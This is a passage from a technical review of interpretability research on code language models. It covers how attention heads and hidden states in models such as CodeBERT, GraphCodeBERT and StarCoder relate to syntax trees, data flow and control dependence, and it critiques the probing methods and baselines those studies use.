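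The averages hide large differences between types of link. For CuBERT on Python, the scores were:

| Link | Best head | Best fixed distance | Distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` to `else` | 92.7 | 5.7 | 17 |
| `if` body to `else` body | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12 |
| `if` to its body | 31.5 | 23.1 | 7 |
| `for` to its body | 30.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| variable to assigned value | 39.8 | 71.2 | 2 |
| `while` condition to body | 16.2 | 48.5 | 4 |
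| function to its arguments | 59.3 | 93.2 | 2 |

Fixed distances do so well because short, conventional code puts related tokens the same distance apart, as the running example shows. In `total = 0`, the value is two tokens after the variable. For both the `for` on line 3 and the `if` on line 4, the first token of the body is seven tokens after the keyword, counting the line break and the indent.

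The score of 92.7 percent for `if` and `else` is some evidence that the head follows grammar, since the distance between the two words varies so much. Its failures, however, are consistent with matching nearby keywords. Shen and colleagues examined 50 of the failures in Python, and 34 involved nested `if` statements or several close together. In another example, the body of the `if` contained a `while`, and the head attended to that instead of the `else`. Keyword matching and parsing give different results on nested statements because a parser has to keep track of which `else` belongs to which `if`.

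Other failures were near misses. When a head failed to link a function to its arguments, 45 of the 50 errors in Python landed on a parenthesis, usually one token away from the right answer. For loops and their bodies, 46 of 50 landed on whitespace. Counting any token of the target as correct raised CuBERT to 64.3 percent on Python, just above the fixed-distance baseline at 63.6 but below the combined baseline at 66.8. A token next to the right one may well carry the information the model needs, so the strict scores probably understate what the heads do. Even so, a high score does not show that a head represents a syntax tree, because a rule that uses no tree scores higher.

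### Combining the heads of a layer

Both studies score one head at a time and would miss structure that several heads hold jointly. *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2022) combined the heads of a layer by taking the largest weight that any of the 12 heads gives each pair of tokens. It then kept only the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the highest total weight that connects all the tokens without forming a loop.

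In CodeBERT's early layers these trees mostly joined neighboring tokens, while in the last layer they joined tokens further apart. Zhang and colleagues also trained CodeBERT further to summarize Python code. Across 1,000 Python samples, they found that this version produced 1,826 links between two occurrences of `self`, which a Python method uses to refer to its own object, and 122 links between `def` and `return`. The original CodeBERT produced only nine links between `def` and `return`, so that relation came almost entirely from the extra training.

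The `self` links resemble data flow, but simple name matching would produce them too, because in ordinary code every `self` in a method refers to the same object. Name matching would also produce the recovered links from a variable to its previous mention in the text. Control flow, which name matching wouldn't reveal, was mostly missing. A spanning tree always contains one link fewer than there are tokens, however weak the attention, so the existence of a link means little by itself.

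Zhang and colleagues took an existing model that uses a program graph to find and repair wrongly used variables, and replaced its hand-designed graph with one built from attention. The model found and repaired 78.18 percent of the bugs with the hand-designed graph, 77.33 percent with CodeBERT's attention links, and 72.12 percent with a graph that only joined neighboring tokens. The attention links therefore contain information that helps with variables. They didn't test a graph that joins equal names, which might have produced much of the same improvement.

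### The choice of threshold and the missing links

An attention weight counts as a link only if it exceeds the threshold of 0.3. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand et al., 2024) found that only 0.14 percent of CodeBERT's attention values do. This is partly because the weights a token gives out sum to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3, which is at most 1 percent in a program of 300 tokens. With so few links, a head can have high precision, meaning that most of its links are correct, but low recall, meaning that it misses nearly all the related pairs. The heads with the best precision often did little more than attend to the next token.

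Anand and colleagues balanced the two with the F-score, which peaked at a threshold of 0.05. At that threshold, on 3,000 Python programs, the best heads covered 30 to 40 percent of the syntax-tree links and about half of the data-flow links. In encoders, coverage fell in the deeper layers, whereas Wan and colleagues found the reverse. Which layers appear to represent syntax therefore depends on the threshold and on how one picks the head.

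They then looked for the kinds of link that were missing. For each head, they counted the links they would have to add or delete to turn its attention graph into the syntax tree's graph, and divided by the number of tokens. The result was 1.5 to 2 times as high with identifiers included as with keywords, operators and punctuation alone. In one example, a head linked `if` to the operator `is` but not to the variable `ignore` in the same condition. They concluded that attention does not encode the links between syntactic tokens and identifiers, and that models therefore cannot follow which branch a program takes.

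The measure supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose including identifiers adds ten links to the tree's graph, and a head already has four of them. Those four no longer need to be deleted, but the other six must be added, so the number of edits rises by two. This number rises whenever the head has fewer than half of the new links, so a rise doesn't mean that the head has none of them.

Anand and colleagues tested models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and the attention weights of the larger ones matched the syntax tree less well. CodeGen, a 3.7-billion-parameter decoder, had almost no matching links in its deeper layers, although it writes much better code than CodeBERT. The researchers suspect that large models rely on memorized code, and suggest that the missing links could be a fundamental limit of transformers. Later transformers are far better at programming, which makes a fundamental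 limit hard to believe.

These models differ in more than size. A decoder's tokens can't attend to later tokens, so its heads can cover at most half of a graph that lists every link in both directions. Large decoders also tend to put much of their attention on the first token, which leaves less for the others. The coverage figures describe the best single head in a layer, so they would fall if larger models divided the same links among more heads. We can't tell from this comparison whether these effects or a real loss of structure explain the results.

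### Relations in the hidden states

Anand and colleagues also examined the hidden states of the same models. In two-dimensional plots, the vectors grouped by kind of token (colons near other colons, for example) rather than by statement. For a more exact test, they used DirectProbe, which needs no trained classifier. It computes the difference between the hidden states of two tokens, sorts many such differences into clusters that each have one label, and uses the clusters to label new pairs.

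A probe of the hidden states in layer 5 of CodeBERT correctly identified 91 percent of the keyword–identifier pairs that share a parent in the syntax tree and 87 percent of those that don't, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the hidden states contain the relation that seemed to be missing from attention. Data flow was also easy to recover. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, the probe correctly labeled 94 percent of pairs in which one variable takes its value from the other, though it also mislabeled 29 percent of unconnected pairs.

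Distances in the tree were harder to predict. For keywords and identifiers between two and six edges apart, accuracy in layer 5 of CodeBERT was 86 percent for the shortest distance and 59 percent for the longest. The five distances were equally common in the data, so guessing would give 20 percent, and the vectors therefore hold a good deal of information about distance, though it is imprecise. Anand and colleagues regard results like these as too poor to distinguish kinds of identifier or forms of condition.

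The larger models again did worse, but the result depends on the layer. In the last layer of CodeT5+ with 2 billion parameters, the method recognized only 48 percent of the pairs without a common parent, compared with 84 percent in layer 10. The last layer mainly prepares the output, so it is a poor place to compare what models represent.

There were usually more clusters than labels, often about twice as many. If each relation corresponded to one direction in the hidden states, one cluster per label would be enough. Anand and colleagues take the extra clusters as evidence that simple linear probes, which other researchers use to recover trees, miss part of the structure.

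### Weights and what they carry

A relation can be clear in the hidden states and faint in the attention weights because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and these vectors differ in length. The output of a head at position i is

output(i) = Σ α(i,j) · f(x(j)), summed over all j

where x(j) is the vector at position j, and f multiplies it by the head's value matrix and output matrix. (This f has nothing to do with the one in Wan and colleagues' formula.) If a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a token whose transformed vector has length 0.5, that token contributes a vector of length 0.3. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8, so the token with the smaller weight matters more.

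Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, repeated the same-parent count for CodeBERT using these lengths instead of the weights. The markers at the start and end of the input get more attention than any other kind of token, but they contribute less than identifiers do. The weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, the leftover weight seems to go to these markers.

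Agreement with the tree was higher in most layers when measured with contributions rather than weights alone. For Python, the best head in layer 2 reached 83.4 percent with contributions and 54.8 percent with weights alone, compared with 76.7 and 38.8 percent in layer 4 and 48.1 and 37.4 percent in layer 12. In layers 3 and 7, agreement was slightly lower with contributions. By this measure, agreement is strongest near the start of the network, whereas Wan and colleagues reported that it was strongest in the last layers.

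The size of the gain is uncertain. Saad and Sharma rescaled the contributions to lie between 0 and 1 and then applied the same threshold of 0.3, which may not select as many links as it does for the weights. They also don't mention excluding adjacent tokens from their definition of related tokens. If adjacent pairs counted, a head that attends to the next token would do very well, and Wan and colleagues had found one in layer 2. The general objection still applies to every count of attention weights in this section, because a large weight on a short vector moves little information.

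### Attention in later decoders

Three studies from 2026 examine attention in newer decoders, but none repeats the comparison with the syntax tree. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) look for attention patterns without choosing a relation in advance. They ran the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2 on Java code with a missing piece and treated each head's table of weights as a 256-by-256-pixel image. They trained a vision model on 72 million of these images to fill in hidden parts, then sorted the images by the vision model's internal representation.

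Some of the patterns were familiar, such as the diagonal lines of induction heads and the vertical lines of heads that attend to one token. Others were squares of various sizes along the diagonal, where groups of neighboring tokens attend to one another. The squares did not appear for random tokens. They may correspond to statements or blocks, since Wan and colleagues saw similar rectangles in CodeBERT around tokens from the same branch of the syntax tree, but Katzy and colleagues did not check whether they do.

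A classifier that received only the type of attention pattern in each head predicted whether StarCoder2 had completed the code correctly. Its accuracy was 55 to 60 percent for identifiers and just over 70 percent for line endings in the largest model, where guessing would give 50. The patterns carry some information about whether a completion is correct, but only a little for identifiers. The method finds recurring patterns but doesn't explain what computation produces them.

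Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, look for such an explanation by describing each head with a short program. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's strongest links and had it write a Python function that predicts the head's weights from the text alone. The fit is the overlap between the real weights A and the predicted weights B:

overlap = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B)

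If a token splits its attention 0.6 to 0.4 between two other tokens, and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.6/1.4, or 43 percent. With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. In some cases the program can replace the head while the model runs, with little loss.

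The fixed-distance and keyword rules in CodeSyntax are also one-line programs, so this method extends the same idea to many more alternative explanations. If a program that picks the next `else` reproduced a head's weights even on nested code, there would be no reason to conclude that the head represents a tree. However, Hayes and colleagues used simple English stories, so nobody yet knows which programs describe the heads that process code. Many of the programs for GPT-2 mostly attend to the first token, and a high overlap with such a head is not evidence about structure.

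The closest check on current coding models concerns variables. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, measured how much attention each head of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B sends from the use of a variable to its definitions:

S(head) = average over uses u of Σ α(u,v), summed over all definitions v of u

In both Python and JavaScript, a few heads had high values and most had low ones. Switching off the eight strongest heads made the models worse at filling in a missing variable. So decoders with billions of parameters also have specialized links between uses and definitions, which Anand and colleagues' results for large models would not have suggested.

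The measure still doesn't distinguish tracing where a variable's value comes from and matching its name. The two give different results only when an earlier mention of the variable is not a source of its value, as in Guo and colleagues' example function. Zhao and Du don't report a separate score for such cases.

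## Recovering the syntax tree from hidden states

Attention weights show where information can move, but the hidden states at a given layer contain what the model has computed so far. If a model builds anything like a syntax tree, its hidden states should contain enough information to reconstruct one. To test this, researchers freeze the model, run it on parsed programs, and train a probe to predict each program's syntax tree from the hidden states.

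### Turning tree distances into vector distances

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning designed the structural probe in 2019 for English sentences, and Wan and colleagues adapted it to code. The probe is a single matrix B that maps each hidden state h to a new vector. Training looks for a B that makes the squared distance between two mapped vectors equal to the number of edges between the two tokens in the syntax tree:

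D(i,j) = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²

loss = Σ over programs of (1/n²) · Σ |T(i,j) − D(i,j)|, summed over all pairs i, j

Here T(i,j) is the distance between tokens i and j in the tree, and n is the number of tokens in the program. The probe uses squared distances because the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up, just as edge lengths add up along a path in a tree. If each edge is a step of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, two tokens four edges apart have a squared distance of 4. With enough dimensions, vectors can represent any tree this way without error.

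Take the three occurrences of `total` on lines 2, 5 and 6 of `sum_positive`, and suppose that hidden states have only three entries:

| Token | Hidden state | After B |
|---|---|---|
| `total`, line 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| `total`, line 5 | (1, 2, 4) | (1, 2) |
| `total`, line 6 | (2, 0, 5) | (2, 0) |

This B keeps the first two entries and drops the third, which might record how far down the file a token is. Between lines 2 and 6, the squared distance is 2² + 0² = 4, which matches the four edges between them in the tree. Between lines 5 and 6, it is 1² + 2² = 5, but the path in the tree has six edges. The pair on lines 2 and 5 has the same error. Training can remove both errors by stretching the second entry by a factor of about 1.12, so that 2 becomes √5 and both squared distances become 1 + 5 = 6. Real hidden states in CodeBERT have 768 entries, and the same B has to work for every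 program.

Wan and colleagues scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted distances have the same order as the true ones and about 0 if they are unrelated. For CodeBERT on Python, the correlation was 0.60 with the raw embeddings, 0.69 after layer 1 and 0.85 after layer 5. GraphCodeBERT scored higher in every layer, but only by 0.01 in layer 5.

The 0.85 should be compared with the 0.60 from raw embeddings. Raw embeddings have not passed through any attention, so each vector depends only on the token itself and possibly its position. If the embeddings leave out position, all three `total` vectors are identical and the probe must predict a distance of 0 for every pair of them, when the true distances are 4, 6 and 6. It still gets the order of distances roughly right across whole programs, because certain tokens usually sit near the top of the tree and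 others deep inside it. If the embeddings include position, the probe can also use the fact that tokens close together in the text are usually close together in the tree.

Much of the 0.85 therefore doesn't require parsing. The evidence for parsing is the rise from 0.60 to 0.85, and some of that rise may come from attention mixing neighboring tokens. A transformer with random weights would also mix them, but Wan and colleagues did not test one.

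### Trees without a trained probe

Wan and colleagues also built trees without training a probe. They measured the difference between each pair of adjacent tokens, split the program where the difference was largest, and then split each part the same way until only single tokens remained. In lines 4 and 5 of `sum_positive`, a large difference between `0` and `total` would separate the condition from the body.

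They compared tokens by their hidden states and also by their attention distributions, meaning the weights that each token gives to all the others. The attention distributions worked better, so the best published scores describe attention rather than hidden states:

| Method | F1 on Python |
|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 16.79 |
| Random tree | 16.93 |
| Left-branching tree | 18.49 |
| CodeBERT, raw embeddings | 19.13 |
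| Right-branching tree | 26.36 |
| CodeBERT, layer 8 | 45.37 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 8 | 51.34 |

A right-branching tree splits off the first token, then the second, and so on, regardless of the code. It beats the other baselines because syntax trees tend to be deeper on the right. Adding a preference for right-branching trees to the models' distances raised the scores to 50.18 and 54.80, so the distances alone did not fully capture this tendency.

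The results varied widely by construct. CodeBERT found 70 percent of assignments, while no baseline found more than 19 percent. It found 41 percent of parameter lists, slightly fewer than the right-branching tree's 44 percent.

Each of these scores is the best among many combinations of layer, head and distance measure, and picking the best requires the correct trees, so the method isn't entirely unsupervised. The scoring is also partly random. To compare a syntax tree with a binary tree, Wan and colleagues represent each inner node by two of its leaves, and when there are several candidates they choose one at random.

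### Rebuilding the tree with its labels

Neither method recovers node labels, such as whether a node is a loop or an assignment. To recover these too, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, turn each tree into a few lists that a probe can predict and that contain everything needed to rebuild the tree.

The lists describe the gaps between neighboring leaves. For each gap, they record the lowest node that contains both leaves, with its height above the leaves and its label. A node with more than two children first gets an extra node, written ∅, so that every split has two sides. For the loop in `sum_positive`, using the simplified tree from the start, the lists are:

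| Neighboring leaves | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `x` and `xs`, line 3 | 4 | For |
| `xs`, line 3, and `x`, line 4 | 3 | ∅ |
| `x` and `0`, line 4 | 1 | Compare |
| `0`, line 4, and `total`, line 5 | 2 | If |
| `total` and `x`, line 5 | 1 | AugAssign |

Rebuilding the tree starts with a cut at the gap with the greatest height. The cut at height 4 separates the loop variable from the rest and creates the For node. The cut at height 3 separates `xs` from the If, and the cut at height 2 separates the condition from the body. Deleting the ∅ node then restores the For node's three children. A separate list holds the labels of nodes with a single child, such as the Return above the last `total`. These nodes contain no gap, so their labels are attached to the leaves.

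The probe first projects each hidden state from 768 dimensions to at most 128. The rows of its projection matrix must have length 1 and be at right angles, so unlike Wan and colleagues' matrix B, it can select directions but not stretch them. The squared distance between two neighboring projections gives the height of the gap between them. Only the order of the heights has to be right, because each cut depends only on which height is greatest. To predict the label, the probe compares the difference between the two projections with a learned vector for each label.

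Hernández López and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer of five models, with 20,000 programs for each of three programming languages. A predicted node counts as correct if its label, first token and last token all match. These are the F1 scores in percent, with the best layer in brackets:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, raw embeddings | 35.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
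| CodeBERT, random layers | 37.1 (10) | 36.4 (11) | 46.9 (11) |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8 (4) | 64.6 (5) | 78.5 (4) |
| RoBERTa | 68.4 (5) | 65.8 (8) | 76.5 (5) |
| CodeT5, encoder | 70.2 (7) | 67.1 (6) | 77.9 (8) |
| CodeBERT | 75.1 (5) | 71.9 (5) | 81.3 (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5 (4) | 72.0 (4) | 82.2 (5) |

The version with random layers keeps CodeBERT's trained embeddings but replaces all the weights above them with random ones. It scores about the same as the embeddings alone, so the probe can't parse by itself from arbitrary vectors. Training the layers roughly doubles the score on Python, which is much better evidence than Wan and colleagues' correlation.

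RoBERTa was trained on ordinary text, yet its score on Python is about four fifths of the way from the random layers' score to GraphCodeBERT's. It is unlikely to have learned what an augmented assignment is from books and encyclopedia articles. More likely, training on text teaches a model to represent which words belong together, which brackets match and where phrases begin, and the probe learns from its 20,000 example trees how to convert this into Python's grammar. The score therefore measures how easily the probe can compute a tree from the vectors, not whether the model already contains one.

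An F1 of 75.5 also means that roughly one node in four is wrong or missing. That is a good result for such a simple probe, but a compiler could not use these trees. Hernández López and colleagues do not report how many trees were completely correct, and they leave it to later work to determine which constructs fail.

They also varied the number of dimensions and got the best scores with 64 to 128. From this they conclude that the models store syntax compactly, in 8 to 17 percent of the space. The upper end of that range partly reflects the design of the probe. Its matrix can't stretch or shrink anything, so with close to 768 dimensions it can only rotate the vectors, and information unrelated to syntax distorts the distances. A probe that could shrink the directions unrelated to syntax might not get worse with more dimensions. The result also doesn't show that the remaining dimensions contain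 no syntax. Testing that would require removing the 128 dimensions and probing what is left.

### An English model as the baseline

RoBERTa's score fits a pattern that was the main subject of two earlier studies by Karmakar and Robbes. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021), they trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of three code models and of BERT, which learned from English text. In one task, the classifiers identified the type of a syntax-tree node from 20 options. BERT scored 89.9 percent, more than CodeBERT (89.5) and GraphCodeBERT (85.5) but less than CodeBERTa (92.6).

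Predicting a node's type is a poor test of parsing because the token alone is often enough to identify the type. A classifier that learned only the usual type for each token would score well with vectors from any model that represents different tokens distinctly.

Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, extended the comparison to 15 tasks and eight code models. Each task had 10,000 Java methods with equally common answers, and for nearly all tasks the classifier saw a single summary vector per method. These are some of the results, in percent:

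| Task | Guessing | BERT | Best code model | Code models below BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of keyword or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 0 of 8 |
| Have two neighboring tokens changed places? | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 1 of 8 |
| Greatest depth of indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Number of loops, conditions and similar structures | 10 | 31.8 | 39.5 | 5 of 8 |
| Number of independent paths through the method | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 6 of 8 |

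The task with swapped tokens separates the models best. `int foo = 4` and `int = foo 4` contain the same tokens, so a model can't tell them apart by counting tokens. BERT barely beats guessing, and only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT do clearly better, at 71 and 69 percent.

On the structural tasks, most code models did worse than BERT. Karmakar and Robbes attribute this to weak code models rather than a strong BERT, and suspect that the cause is training objectives borrowed from ordinary language. The experimental design may also have contributed, because the researchers removed line breaks and tabs, so a model had to infer indentation depth from braces, and the probe had to read the result from a single vector. A model might represent the nesting accurately at each token without combining that information in one vector. CodeT5 did better than RoBERTa on all three languages in AST-Probe, which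 reads every token's vector.

### What a high score can hide

A probe can succeed by learning the task on its own or by exploiting surface cues, and the model may never use the information the probe recovers. Researchers have developed controls for each problem.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, say 7 for every `total` and 3 for every `x`, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have no structure, so the probe can only memorize them. If a probe scores 90 percent on node types and 85 percent on arbitrary labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity. A weaker probe that scores 85 and 40 percent is better evidence about the model. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Hernández López and colleagues ran this control, though a model with random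 layers serves part of the same purpose.

Minimum description length accounts for how difficult a property is for a probe to extract. It is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels for a dataset when both sides already have the hidden states. With 20 equally likely node types, each label takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A probe that gives the right label a probability of 90 percent reduces this to 0.15 bits, but the total must also include the information needed to describe the probe. One way to include it is to send the labels in batches, retraining the probe on everything sent so far. Labels sent before the probe becomes accurate take more bits. If a property is easy to read from the hidden states, the probe becomes accurate early and the total is low.

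Final accuracy can hide this difference. One task in Karmakar and Robbes's earlier study was to spot misspelled Java types such as `flaot`. With 10,000 examples each, GraphCodeBERT reached 97 percent and BERT 87 percent, but GraphCodeBERT needed only 100 examples to beat BERT's 87 percent. There was no similar advantage for node types, which suggests that the code models made those no easier to read than BERT did.

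To test whether surface cues could explain a probe's accuracy, one can train a classifier on the program text alone. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, did this for five decoders with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Their probes predict a variable's role rather than its place in the tree, but the same controls would work for syntax. For variables that hold the best value found so far, such as `best` in `best = max(best, x)`, the probes reached an average precision of 0.95, where guessing gives 0.50. A simple classifier that counted short strings of characters in the preceding code reached 0.90.

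Vasson and colleagues then edited programs so that a variable lost its role while most of the text stayed the same. Across all roles, the probes scored the original above the edited version in 81 to 88 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent for the text-only classifier, so the hidden states contain some information beyond surface cues. But the probes still assigned the old role to about 70 percent of the edited variables, a weakness that would not have shown up in a test on unedited code.

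They also pushed the hidden states of three of the models in the direction associated with a role while the models were writing code. This often changed the roles of the variables in the output but also broke the programs. These directions were not clearly better than random ones at changing roles in programs that still passed their tests. A property can thus be easy to read from a model without giving much control over what the model does. The studies of syntax trees in this section did not attempt such interventions, so they are evidence that the structure can be decoded, but not that the model uses it.

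A model can also perform well when little syntax can be recovered from it. *DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) examined four small models that are not transformers and take syntax trees or control-flow graphs directly as input. Two detect duplicated code and two summarize programs. For one of the duplicate detectors, AST-NN, the probe predicted the details of the tree with only about 8 percent accuracy, although the model is good at finding duplicates. Accuracy rose to 97 percent or more when the probe only had to predict whether each node has children. Part of that rise comes from the yes-or-no question being much easier, but AST-NN evidently keeps a rough outline of the tree and discards most of the rest.

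The highest score on a detailed question was 98.5 percent, for control-flow graph edges in a model called FuncGNN. The model receives these edges as input, so it may merely have preserved them.

### Which layers hold the syntax

In Wan and colleagues' tests of 12-layer encoders, the distance probe did best in layer 5, the trees built from attention were best in layer 8, and the attention heads that agreed most with the syntax tree were in layers 11 and 12. AST-Probe did best in layers 4 to 8, which is consistent with the distance probe's result.

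These results are compatible because attention alignment and linear probes measure different things. A head in layer 11 computes its weights from layer 10's hidden states. If the middle layers already encode which tokens belong together, a later head can use that information to connect them, so strong alignment in a late layer doesn't mean that the tree first appears there. The last layers also prepare the output, which can make the tree harder for a linear probe to extract, even if it is still there.

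The claim that deeper layers capture syntax better holds only for the best-aligned heads, and only with Wan and colleagues' high threshold for attention weights. At a lower threshold, Anand and colleagues found that agreement between attention and syntax declined with depth. In the encoders studied so far, the tree as a whole is easiest to decode from the middle layers.

In INSPECT, simpler properties were easiest to read in other layers: the type of a keyword in the first layer, the counts of loops and paths in the early-middle layers, and swapped tokens and misplaced identifiers in the late layers.

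This variety may explain why results from newer models seem to contradict AST-Probe's. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) probed two decoders, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for the types of syntax-tree nodes. Accuracy was lowest in the middle layers, where AST-Probe's scores for encoders were highest. These layers also responded least to changes in wording and syntax, and Yin and colleagues conclude that the layers represent the meaning of code independently of the programming language.

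Decoders may organize syntax differently, but the two probes also measure different things. The type of a node is often clear from the token itself, which would make it easy to read in early layers. It could become easy to read again in the last layers, because a decoder has to choose a next token that fits the grammar. The nesting of a whole function can't be read from single tokens and takes several layers to work out. Separating these explanations requires running the same tree probe on both kinds of model.

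*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that labels for what a program does were easiest to predict from layers about halfway through CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. A probe could also identify the programming language almost perfectly from nearly every layer, so the middle layers still retain some information about surface form. Both probes used one averaged vector per program, so the results are little evidence of how the models represent syntax trees.

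### Why decoders need a different probe

Other work has also used AST-Probe. For example, *CoHalLo* (2025) applies the probe's tree encoding to a model that detects hallucinated code. Applying a tree probe to a decoder raises a problem that doesn't arise with encoders.

Because of the causal mask, a decoder's hidden state at the `x` on line 4 of `sum_positive` is the same whether the line continues as `x > 0` or as `x + 1 > 0`. But `x` is six edges from the `total` on line 2 in the first syntax tree and seven in the second, because the addition has its own node. The hidden states at `total` and `x` are both computed before the programs differ, so a structural probe predicts the same distance for both and gets at least one wrong. The model may represent the correct tree a few tokens later, at positions the probe doesn't use to predict this distance.

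Vasson and colleagues measured how much a probe's results for variable roles depend on which token's hidden state it reads. Probes that read the hidden state at the variable's own name ranked the original program above the edited one in 50 to 59 percent of pairs, close to guessing. Probes that read it at the end of the statement did so in 79 to 92 percent. Karmakar and Robbes had dropped two decoders, CodeGPT and CodeGen, from INSPECT because they scored so low, and suggested that decoders might be harder to probe. A low score at one position is therefore weak evidence that a decoder lacks the structure.

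## Recovering variable use, control dependence and execution state from hidden states

A syntax tree describes how the parts of a program fit together, but not what happens when the program runs. The tree of `sum_positive` doesn't show that line 5 may never run, or that the returned `total` can come from either of two lines. Researchers have also used probes to look for this kind of information. Most of their evidence concerns variables, and far less concerns control flow.

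### Links between statements

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, trained probes to recognize three kinds of link between statements: control-flow edges, data-flow edges, which the study calls data dependences, and control dependences. A control dependence leads from a condition to a statement if the condition decides whether that statement runs. In `sum_positive` the three often disagree:

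| From | To | Control flow | Control dependence | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total = 0`, line 2 | loop, line 3 | yes | no | no |
| loop, line 3 | `if`, line 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| `if`, line 4 | `total += x`, line 5 | yes | yes | no |
| `total += x`, line 5 | loop, line 3 | yes | no | no |
| loop, line 3 | `return`, line 6 | yes | no | no |
| `total = 0`, line 2 | `return`, line 6 | no | no | yes |

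The study covers seven models. Four are small: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UnixCoder and the encoder of CodeT5. The larger ones are StarCoder and CodeLlama, which are decoders, and CodeT5+, which has an encoder followed by a decoder. The probe receives the hidden states of two pieces of a program, condenses each piece into one vector, and passes both vectors to a small neural network that predicts whether the link exists. Its score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

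MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN the wrong ones. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe 1. A probe that is right about 70 of 100 linked pairs and 70 of 100 unlinked pairs scores 0.40, and one that is right about 90 of each scores 0.80. These are the approximate ranges across all models and layers, in percent:

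| Link | Small models, Java | Small models, C and C++ | Larger models, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control dependence | 75–80 | 75–80 | 75–85 |
| Data dependence | 64–68 | 60–62 | 55–70 |
| Control flow | 35–45 | 25–35 | 30–50 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models capture control flow less well than data dependence and control dependence. But the pairs of statements also differ in how many clues they contain. Two statements with a data dependence share a variable name, and a control dependence always starts at a condition. Two statements with a control-flow edge may have nothing in common, and whether the edge exists can depend on the lines between them, as it does for the loop and the `return`.

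The ranges include the raw embeddings, which contain no context. For data dependence in the small models, the embeddings score within about eight points of the best layer, so the probe can get most of its score by comparing the tokens in the two pieces. Ma and colleagues ran neither control tasks nor a model with random weights. The order of the scores also depends on the task. Data dependence scored higher than control dependence when the probe had to predict whether two statements, possibly far apart, belong to the same network of dependences.

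CodeT5 did best on both kinds of dependence and GraphCodeBERT was slightly ahead on control flow, while UnixCoder fell behind after layer 7. The larger models had no clear advantage, and their early layers scored higher than their late ones on all three links. StarCoder's scores dropped the most with depth, and CodeT5+'s fell abruptly where the decoder begins. Ma and colleagues suspect that large models contain these links but mix them with so much other information that a probe has trouble finding them. They caution that a low score only means a property is hard to observe.

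### Attention to dependent statements

Ma and colleagues also counted the attention heads that give more weight to linked tokens than to all other tokens together, using a significance test over many inputs. The counts for Java are:

| Model | Control dependence | Control flow | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 65 | 129 | 133 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71 | 136 | 135 |
| UnixCoder | 50 | 99 | 23 |
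| CodeT5 | 77 | 130 | 111 |
| CodeT5+, encoder | 199 | 315 | 247 |
| CodeT5+, decoder | 0 | 371 | 318 |
| StarCoder | 0 | 1,372 | 1,253 |
| CodeLlama | 0 | 423 | 100 |

Each small model has 144 heads, each half of CodeT5+ has 384, and StarCoder has 1,920. In most models, many heads count as control-flow heads, although control flow was the hardest link to decode. Control dependence has the fewest heads, although it was the easiest to decode. Distance may explain part of this. Statements that run one after another are usually adjacent in the code, so any head that favors nearby tokens counts as a control-flow head.

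Ma and colleagues attribute the zeros for decoders to the decoder's focus on predicting the next token, but the causal mask offers a simpler explanation. In an encoder, a condition can attend to every statement it controls, whereas in a decoder those statements come later, so attention between the two can only run from the statements back to the few tokens of the condition.

The counts can't be used to identify heads that specialize in tracing variables either, because nearly every head qualified. On the C and C++ programs, 1,844 of StarCoder's 1,920 heads qualified for control flow and 1,892 for data dependence, so at least 1,816 qualified for both.

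### From a variable to its type

*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) examines a narrower relation, between a variable and its declared type. It looks for attention heads whose largest weight at a variable's name falls on the type, for example from `x` to `int`. A head had to do this in every example of three generated datasets, in Python, Java and Go. Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B all contain such heads. In Python and Go, the type follows the name in a declaration, so a decoder can attend from the name to the type only when the variable appears again.

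The next experiment used probes, small neural networks trained to predict a variable's type from the hidden state at its name. Probes trained only on Python identified types in Java and Go with 91 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the model. The weakest transfer was in Pythia, where a probe trained on Go got 72 percent of the Java types right. The models therefore represent types in much the same way in all three languages, even though the declarations look different.

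Setting the output of the type-attending heads to zero lowered the probes' accuracy, but unevenly:

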